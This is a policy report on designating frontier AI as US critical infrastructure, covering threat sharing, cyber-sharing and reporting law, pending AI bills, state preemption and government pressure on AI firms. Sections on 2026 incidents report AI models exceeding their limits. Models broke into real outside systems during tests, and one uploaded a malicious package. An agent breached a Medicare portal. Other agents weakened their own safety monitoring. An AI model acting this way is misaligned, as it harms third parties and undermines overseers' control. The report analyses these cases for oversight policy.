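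| Gold Eagle | Software flaws and fixes | Launched in July 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal contact with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society | Announced in October 2026 |

None of these channels depends on a designation.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the nearest thing to an ISAC for frontier developers. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the forum. The agreement is a private arrangement, so members still need a separate way to get classified intelligence. Its usefulness also depends on membership, because developers outside the forum may not hear its warnings.

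CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to the companies' models before and after release. CAISI tests what models can do and how they fail. It can tell a developer about a security flaw in its product, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, but it does not run a service that warns the industry about hackers.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to set it up together. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, the CISA official responsible for cybersecurity, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched since, and it has already taken longer than the 13 months between the designation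 of election systems and the opening of the EI-ISAC.

It may also serve a different group. The plan describes a centre that spreads warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, so a hospital worried about its AI software could be as typical a member as OpenAI. Such a centre would be closer to the EI-ISAC, because many of its members would know less than the people sending the warnings. AI companies would mainly supply information.

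The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to deal with software flaws. The administration says Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from different industries, coordinates checks on them, decides which are most urgent, and sends out advice on fixing them. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports, but gave no figures for flaws received or fixed. Trump ordered its creation in the same June executive order, which put the Treasury secretary in charge of building it with other agencies, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm.

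K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that taking part is voluntary, and Gold Eagle does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was likely to take part, but that the administration had not said at launch which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. A company would want to know how the data would be protected before handing over a list of unfixed flaws in the country's software. Gold Eagle also does not directly address stolen weights, distillation or insiders.

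In October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the project. A month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of it, and experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA won over election officials by sending the same people to their conferences for years, and a new White House group has no such relationships.

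The task force has at least discussed the right subject. On 12 November it considered standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters.

### The 2015 law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for this sharing. People often call it CISA 2015, although it predates the agency with the same acronym. The law protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. It also exempts what they share from federal and state public records laws. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

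The law was in force in early December 2026 but close to expiring. It had lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it through temporary funding bills. FDD (2026), the think tank where Montgomery works, describes an extension to 30 January 2026 and a plan for another to 30 September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a later bill moved the expiry date to 11 December.

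Three dozen business groups, including some that represent critical infrastructure sectors, have urged Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They want the annual defence bill to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

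A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties, and the House Homeland Security Committee backed one unanimously in 2025. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) links this demand to his anger over CISA's past efforts to influence what platforms removed, including posts about the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency. The old dispute over election posts has weakened the legal protection that AI companies would rely on.

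It is debatable how much the uncertainty has affected sharing. Michael Daniel, who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2016 and now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. But his members already had agreements in place and were used to sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and an AI-ISAC would be new.

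Daniel also wants Congress to update the law for AI. He thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add terms such as distillation attacks. The law protects, for example, information about "malicious reconnaissance, including anomalous patterns of communications", aimed at learning about a threat or a security weakness. Thousands of accounts asking Claude to solve programming problems may be an anomalous pattern. But the people behind them are looking for answers rather than a weakness, so a company's lawyers might hesitate to approve sharing information about them.

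Designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure could help shield the weaknesses that companies report to the government from public records requests, as the election designation did for offices that reported theirs to DHS. An AI company can already argue that it qualifies for this protection as part of the information technology sector, but a designation would make that argument easier to win. It would not create the broader protection against lawsuits, which comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

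### Antitrust

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

The case is about the pace of development and does not directly affect the sharing of lists of hostile addresses. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But private plaintiffs like these subscribers can still sue, so the protection in the 2015 law is more useful to the companies than that statement.

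The law's protection also has limits that matter for AI, since it does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Two companies may warn each other about an attacker's methods, but if they exchange lists of suspicious customers and agree to refuse them service, they come closer to what the law excludes. The same problem arises if one company tells another that its new model finds dangerous flaws and the two then discuss delaying their releases. Security staff could limit themselves to warnings about attackers, but their chief executives may want to discuss refusing customers or delaying releases.

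Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for ordinary threat sharing. It would help much less with an agreement to slow down, because that agreement would itself limit competition.

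### ANCHOR-CI

Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI, the replacement for CIPAC, allows four kinds of council. These are sector councils, which continue from CIPAC; cross-sector councils, which deal with links between sectors; regional councils; and industry councils, which serve industries that span several sectors.

An industry council seems well suited to AI companies. *ANCHOR-CI*, an HSToday article by former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray, lists data centre operators, cloud providers and "advanced technology firms" among those that don't fit neatly into the old sectors. CISA could presumably give them their own council.

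CISA also has much more control than it had under CIPAC, which let industries choose their own representatives and largely run their own councils. The agency now approves the councils, their leaders and their members, and its director can appoint more. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) argues that this could let CISA bring companies together faster when a threat appears. Murray warns that the councils could lose the independence that made them useful for frank discussion.

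State and local officials held nearly all the votes on the election council. AI companies, by contrast, would join a council whose membership a presidential appointee could change, and that appointee might favour some companies over their rivals. FDD suggests publishing clear eligibility rules and letting sectors nominate their own members, which would reduce the risk.

DHS exempted ANCHOR-CI from the open-meetings law for federal advisory bodies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. CyberScoop called this a key difference from CIPAC, but CISA (2023) shows that CIPAC's charter contained the same exemption. Companies can therefore meet officials in private again.

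Industry groups also say ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says those protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without exposure to antitrust claims or regulators. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the same complaint and also raises concerns about the framework's two-year term, which DHS can renew. But FDD says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections. The two sides may mean different protections, with FDD referring mainly to the exemption for private meetings.

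The 2015 law would fill part of the gap while it remains in force, because it protects the exchange of threat information wherever it happens. It would help less with a long, frank discussion of why a company's defences failed. An AI company describing how someone nearly stole its weights might reasonably fear that a regulator in the room would open an investigation, or that a customer's lawyer would later ask for the notes.

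After DHS ended CIPAC, the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until legal protections returned, according to FDD. AI companies may be at least as cautious, since they are only starting to work with federal officials, while oil companies had done so for years.

### Data centre operators

Threat sharing for compute would require fewer new arrangements. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the largest data centers and have no more need for free scans than the AI developers do. But there are also many smaller operators, and CISA's free services would help them more, since some of them probably resemble the counties that could not afford their own testing.

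They also face more familiar threats. In April 2026 CISA warned that Iranian affiliates could attack the control systems of utilities and other infrastructure, and in July it warned that Russian hackers were targeting vulnerable network devices in several sectors, according to S&P Global. Data centres have network devices and control systems for power and cooling, so their staff could use these warnings without any AI expertise. Operators could report drones or attempted break-ins through the information technology ISAC, which already has a group for data centre operators.

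ANCHOR-CI's regional councils may suit data centres better than a national council of AI companies. The company that runs a site, the utility that powers it and the local police need to know each other before a substation fails. Murray doubts that a company with sites across the country could join every regional council, and FDD warns that companies with few staff could face duplicate meetings. Both problems would be smaller in places such as northern Virginia, where many data centres share the same grid.

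## Would a designation make AI safer, or only protect it?

A critical infrastructure designation would help protect frontier AI developers from thieves and saboteurs, but it would do much less to protect other people from the models. It would not let any agency test a model, delay its release or shut it down. Supporters expect it to lead to one binding duty, to report cyber incidents, but a developer would mostly not have to report that its own model had broken into someone else's system. Members of Congress have written bills to address such harm, but none had become law by early December 2026.

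### Targets and sources of harm

In 2017, the concern about election systems was only that someone would attack them. Thieves and saboteurs may go after a frontier model too, but a customer can also misuse it to attack a hospital, for example, and the model can do damage on its own while carrying out a task.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which makes the main case for designating AI, treats it almost entirely as a target. ARI assesses the risks by asking which outside actors have the intent and capability to harm the AI sector. It opens its paper with Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of serious software flaws, and warns that attackers could use such abilities while hospitals and utilities rush to fix their systems. But most of its recommendations are about defending models like Mythos rather than how people use them.

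Other critical infrastructure is both a target and a possible source of harm. A saboteur could attack a nuclear reactor, and an accident there could contaminate the surrounding land. Nuclear power is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but its safety rules come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses each reactor. Supporters can fairly say that nobody expects a designation to do a regulator's job, though frontier AI currently has no such regulator.

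Security and safety overlap most on the theft of model weights. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts only while the model runs on servers the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards and try to train the refusals out of it. Keeping weights secure therefore prevents some misuse, and this is the best safety argument for a designation. The argument doesn't apply to models whose weights are public, or to harm done by paying customers or by the model itself.

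### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

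An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Nobody had attacked Anthropic or OpenAI in these cases, so the threat briefings and security clearances that come with a designation would have made no difference. Free security testing might have helped a little, because a CISA team examining Anthropic's test network could have noticed the open connection. But an AI developer can hire its own testers, and CISA has no particular skill in fixing the separate problem of the models' recklessness.

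A designation could have been more useful afterwards. A developer that belongs to a coordinating council or an ISAC has contacts in other sectors and could warn a victim within hours. The developer could still choose not to, and an American council would have been little help to the Australian government.

### What the lead agency could do

Under ARI's plan, the lead agency for AI would work with companies on security standards, identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and arrange for intelligence agencies to assess threats to the sector. These measures would help keep AI systems running and out of the wrong hands. The agency could not enforce its published standards without a law, and ARI separately asks Congress for enforceable ones.

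Part of the plan could speed up AI development. ARI wants the lead agency to coordinate the use of financing, faster permits and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industrial production, so that companies can build AI infrastructure sooner. That makes sense if the main danger is a shortage of secure computing capacity, but people who think developers are already moving too fast would see it as a drawback. The election designation included nothing similar.

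### What companies would have to report

ARI argues that a designation would bring AI companies under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. No private company has to report under CIRCIA yet. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. As of 10 November, the rule was still under review and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

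Once the rule takes effect, a covered organisation will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA will be able to subpoena organisations that fail to report and refer them to the Justice Department. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) quotes an industry estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply.

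CISA's draft rule (2024) would probably cover the largest AI developers even without a designation. It would apply to organisations in any of the 16 sectors that exceed the federal size limit for a small business, and to those of any size that knowingly supply software or services to the federal government. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to place outside the information technology sector and are far too big to count as small businesses.

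Creating a new AI sector might even make coverage less certain. Congress defined a covered organisation as one in a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", which listed 16 sectors in 2013. A company that was only in a new, seventeenth sector could argue that the law does not cover it. Making AI a subsector of information technology, as Johnson made elections a subsector of Government Facilities, would avoid that argument.

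The draft rule counts an incident as reportable if it has at least one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify. Distillation is more doubtful, because the people who do it use the model much as other customers do and may never break into a computer system.

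CIRCIA is poorly suited to harm done by a model, because it requires a report only from a covered organisation that "experienced" the incident. When a Claude model broke into an outside system, the system's owner experienced the incident and Anthropic did not. CISA's draft treats the cause as irrelevant, so a covered owner would have to report a serious break-in whether an AI agent or a criminal did it. But the 72-hour reporting period would not start until the owner noticed the break-in. The developer might have a complete log of what its agent did and still have no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA or the victim.

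Misconduct by AI agents inside a developer's own network is harder to classify. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The draft covers only events that jeopardise a system "without lawful authority", and lawyers could disagree about whether an agent working under an employee's permissions has that authority.

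Reporting rules written for AI start from what the model did. In its July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this
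- harm from a catastrophic risk

Only the last requires harm to have happened, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests would probably have counted as loss of control. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department.

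California already collects confidential reports of critical safety incidents from frontier developers, according to the state emergency services office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the state's definition of these incidents, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The 2026 break-ins probably would not have counted. A federal law modelled on the July bill would fill this gap, but a designation would not.

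### The order and the bills written for safety

President Trump set up a voluntary testing scheme without a designation in June 2026, through Executive Order 14409. Developers may give the government a covered frontier model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release. The administration soon went further and effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes this restriction as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". More recently, the administration's Super Intelligence Force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

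Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could not block the release, and the developer would not have to fix any problems the agency found. The government would at least learn what a model can do before the public gets it, which a designation cannot guarantee. But the NSA would then have another copy of the weights to guard.

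Three proposals from the House and Senate would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Testing before release | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
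| Designation | Proposed | None | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary, by the government | None in the voluntary scheme |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Bill | Compulsory access for the NSA | None |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Bill | By independent organisations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Bill | By independent organisations | Yes, and every covered release needs approval |
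| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | By government evaluators inside the company | Yes |

The revised FRONTIER Act would add power to stop a model but no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would amount to a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and be tested both before a company uses them internally and before release. Anthropic's models broke out during tests, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Even testing before internal use would not be enough if the tests were badly contained.

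The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The owner of a system that an escaped agent broke into could then sue the developer. The act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. The first three authors think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

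The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately.

### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of a designation can point out that Congress is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to start again. A president could designate AI with a memorandum, which would give officials a reason to meet the companies regularly and learn how their security works. When Congress did create a regulator, the new agency could draw on people who already knew the industry.

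The election designation itself was quick, but its council and its ISAC took nine months or more to start work. DHS was helping most states before the designation. CAISI likewise already has testing agreements with AI companies, so a designation might extend those contacts to more companies and more security staff.

Critics can argue that a designation would make stronger rules less likely, because a president could present it as action on AI safety and companies would get help without accepting limits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made a similar argument about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, warning that passing a weak law while Congress was ready to act could forestall a stronger one. A designation is weaker than that bill, but it is harder to mistake for a full set of AI rules, and it would not stop Congress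 from passing one.

ARI wants mandatory safety rules as well as the designation. Less than a month after calling for the designation, it joined organisations including Consumer Reports in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026). They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". But the president and Congress could choose to deliver only the easier of the two measures.

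Elections offer some support for the critics' worry. From 2017 to 2025, federal agencies gave election offices free help, but no federal rule required those offices to accept a scan, fix a known flaw or report a breach. CISA's draft CIRCIA rule came closest, but it is still not in force almost ten years after the designation. It would cover governments serving at least 50,000 people and, explicitly, the companies that supply voting systems and voter registration databases.

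But the voluntary help is probably not why Congress passed no mandate. States run elections and most of their officials opposed federal rules, so Congress would probably have struggled to pass them anyway. Meanwhile, many states passed their own requirements for paper records and audits, so free federal help did not make legislatures complacent. Unlike states, AI developers have no constitutional role to protect, which makes federal rules easier to justify, but they have far more money than county clerks to lobby against them.

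Pipelines are a better example of how voluntary help turns into rules. The Transportation Security Administration could issue orders soon after the Colonial Pipeline attack because Congress had already given it the power to do so. If a serious AI incident happened while AI had only a designation, the lead agency would have contacts and perhaps expertise, but it could only ask the companies to stop.

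The second objection is that the same agency would have to both help and oversee. Election officials trusted CISA largely because it could not order them to do anything. CISA now faces this problem in all its sectors. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September the agency was finalising the CIRCIA reporting rule while setting up its new industry councils. One security executive told Poireault that CIRCIA would turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority".

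An AI company whose model weights were nearly stolen might hesitate to tell everything to an agency with subpoena power. CIRCIA reduces this risk by barring the use of a submitted report as evidence in enforcement actions, though regulators could still investigate the incident itself. The same conflict could arise without designation. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would set limits on the developers it now helps to find flaws, and they might become less willing to volunteer bad news.

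### Designating compute and regulating models separately

Congress and the president could avoid some of these problems by treating compute as critical infrastructure and regulating models through a separate law. Losing a large data centre can disrupt payments and transport, as happened in the Amazon outage of 2025 and the Iranian strikes of 2026. CISA understands the threats to data centres, such as drones, power cuts and network intrusions, and would help operators protect their sites. A regulator in the Commerce Department would test models and could stop them. An AI developer could then seek help with a break-in at a data centre from an agency that doesn't regulate its models.

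This split resembles the one in nuclear power, where one body helps protect the plants and another licenses them. It also spares CISA from judging whether a model is safe, which the agency has never done.

One objection is that data centres already belong to existing sectors, so a new designation would add little. Another is that designating compute is the wrong way to prevent the theft of model weights. A compute sector would leave out the developer's staff, contractors and office systems unless the separate law on models also set security standards for developers.

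Some companies would also deal with both agencies. Google builds frontier models and runs the data centres they train in, so it would talk to CISA about one part of an intrusion and to Commerce about another. The two agencies would need a rule for sharing what the company told them, and that sharing would bring back some of the conflict between help and oversight.

Disclosure can also create a security risk. Warner's data centre bill would require sites that need 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity use and backup power, including the fuel they store. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would have to publish annual reports. Neighbours have good reasons to want those figures, but someone planning to cut a site's power would want them too. By contrast, a designation lets operators give the government details of their weaknesses without making them public.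 Congress would have to decide which facts about a data centre to publish and which to keep confidential.

Protecting compute may also make a dangerous model harder to stop. A resilient network moves work to another site when one fails, which is what hospitals and banks want from a cloud provider. But a regulator's order to take a model offline works only if every site complies and none restarts the model automatically. Operators could build in a way to halt one model without shutting down other customers' work, but a designation would not require this, so the law on models would have to require it.

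## What political costs should an AI designation expect?

A critical infrastructure designation for frontier AI would probably meet less initial resistance than the election designation did, because nobody would have to win over thousands of wary local officials. The bigger risk is that officials would use the security relationship to get other things, as they later did with elections. The federal government has already pressed AI companies, without a designation, over how the military may use their models and when the companies may release them. A designation would give it more contact with the companies and some added leverage. Congress could limit both by statute, but a president acting alone could not bind the next one.

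### Could a designation cancel state AI laws?

In 2017 state officials feared a federal takeover of elections. The closest equivalent for AI is the fear that the federal government will override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers.

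A designation alone could not override these laws. Federal law overrides state law when Congress provides for it, when a company cannot obey both, or when an agency makes binding rules under a power Congress gave it. A designation creates no binding rules, and Congress's 2001 definition of critical infrastructure does not mention overriding state law.

At least one company has tried to use the critical infrastructure label in court. After workers at a Tyson Foods meat plant in Iowa died of COVID-19, their families sued under state law. Tyson argued that the case belonged in federal court, partly because food is a critical infrastructure sector and federal officials had urged its plants to stay open. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a company does not act for the federal government just because its industry is called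 critical. The ruling only settled which court would hear the case, but it suggests that an AI company would get little from the same argument.

CIRCIA, the incident reporting law, would have a small effect on states. Once its reporting rule takes effect, states may not use information that comes solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate that company. California could still use what developers report under California law.

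A more realistic threat to the states is that Congress could bundle a designation with an override of state laws. States would then have to oppose the security measure to keep their laws. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft AI bill with a similar combination. It would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and extended the 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

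### What the federal campaign against state laws has achieved

The campaign had achieved little by early December 2026. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

President Trump then tried an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025, that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. He argued that companies would not invest if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025)). Separate state approvals are a real cost for a company that sells one product nationwide, although only a few states have laws on frontier models.

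The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that a leaked draft of the order criticised California's frontier law, but the final version named only Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. The order exempted child safety laws, some data centre laws and states' own use of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. This was apparently the department's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

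By July Colorado had repealed the law, yet a new federal proposal against state AI laws still singled it out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The repeal is the campaign's best result, but it was partly due to Coloradans who were trying to amend or delay the law before the Justice Department got involved.

In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither case concerned frontier safety.

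Meanwhile, states kept regulating AI, and by June were doing so "increasingly", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive AI framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026)).

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. They alleged, under ordinary laws against deceptive business practices, that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Overriding AI-specific state laws would not necessarily stop suits like these.

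Opinion in Congress has moved the same way. None of the three main frontier AI bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. A president who designated AI and promised not to override state law would probably meet little resistance from the states. A designation that came with an override of state law could revive the opposition that produced the 99 to 1 vote.

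### From security to what chatbots say

CISA's work with election offices led it to forward false posts to social media companies, a practice its staff called switchboarding. A security channel to AI companies could more easily come to be used for flagging political content, because a chatbot answers political questions itself.

A federal official might notice a chatbot giving the wrong voting deadline and tell a contact at the company. Fixing the error would help voters. The same official might later complain about how the chatbot describes a disputed election. If the company adjusted the model in response, the answers could change for everyone, with no deleted post as evidence.

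If officials abused an AI designation to influence chatbots' answers, the abuse would be harder to prove than it was with social media. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost in 2024 because they could not show that the officials they sued were likely to harm them in future. A chatbot's users would usually not know that an official had influenced its answers. The company would know, and it would have a good legal case, because the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views. But the company might choose not to sue, to stay on good terms with the government.

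Federal officials already care about the political leanings of models. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and not ones trained to favour what he called dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

Defenders of the order have a reasonable case. It covers what the government buys, and any customer may refuse a product that gives slanted answers. Trump also wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold to the private market. The problem was real, too, since Google's image generator had depicted America's founders as people of other races in 2024. When Trump signed the December order on state laws, he asked, "Remember Black George Washington?" (Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting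 to Penalize States' Regulatory Efforts*).

Trump administration officials also argue that the states are the ones forcing models to change their answers. The Justice Department (2026) objected that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

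The weak point in this defence is that developers tend to sell much the same model to agencies and the public, so a condition on federal contracts can shape what everyone gets. The officials who judge whether a model is neutral also work for a president with strong views on the subject. The order shows that a government can influence models' output through its contracts, without a designation, though it doesn't show that anyone has censored a chatbot.

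Pressure can come from states too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump poorly when asked to compare recent presidents on antisemitism. Missouri was one of the two states that had sued the Biden administration over its contacts with social media companies.

A designation would add regular private meetings between officials and AI companies about security, a subject that is easy to broaden. CISA's director once described people's ability to tell true from false as infrastructure, and a chatbot that millions of people consult would fit that description better than a county's voting machines.

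### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the June limits

In 2026 DHS made money for states conditional on their election rules, and its secretary suggested putting the same condition on help from CISA. AI companies have faced stronger pressure, and the first major case was a dispute over a military contract.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI faster, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. He also wanted suppliers to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain.

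Anthropic held out. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The US went to war with Iran the next day, and US forces reportedly still used Claude in the campaign.

The label rested on two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which let officials exclude a supplier from certain contracts when an adversary might sabotage its products. Neither depends on whether the supplier belongs to a critical infrastructure sector. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the part of the label based on the second statute while it considered the case.

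In June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos class, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes both steps but names no statute behind either. The testing scheme that Trump set up that month is voluntary and does not let the government block a release. The government needs no legal authority to make a request like the one to OpenAI, but a company receiving it would probably remember what had happened to Anthropic a few months earlier.

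Delaying a model that can find thousands of software flaws may well have been wise, since hospitals and utilities needed time to fix their systems. ARI itself wants the government to be able to pause dangerous models, but under clear rules and a fair procedure. A company facing an informal request has no standard to meet or decision to appeal.

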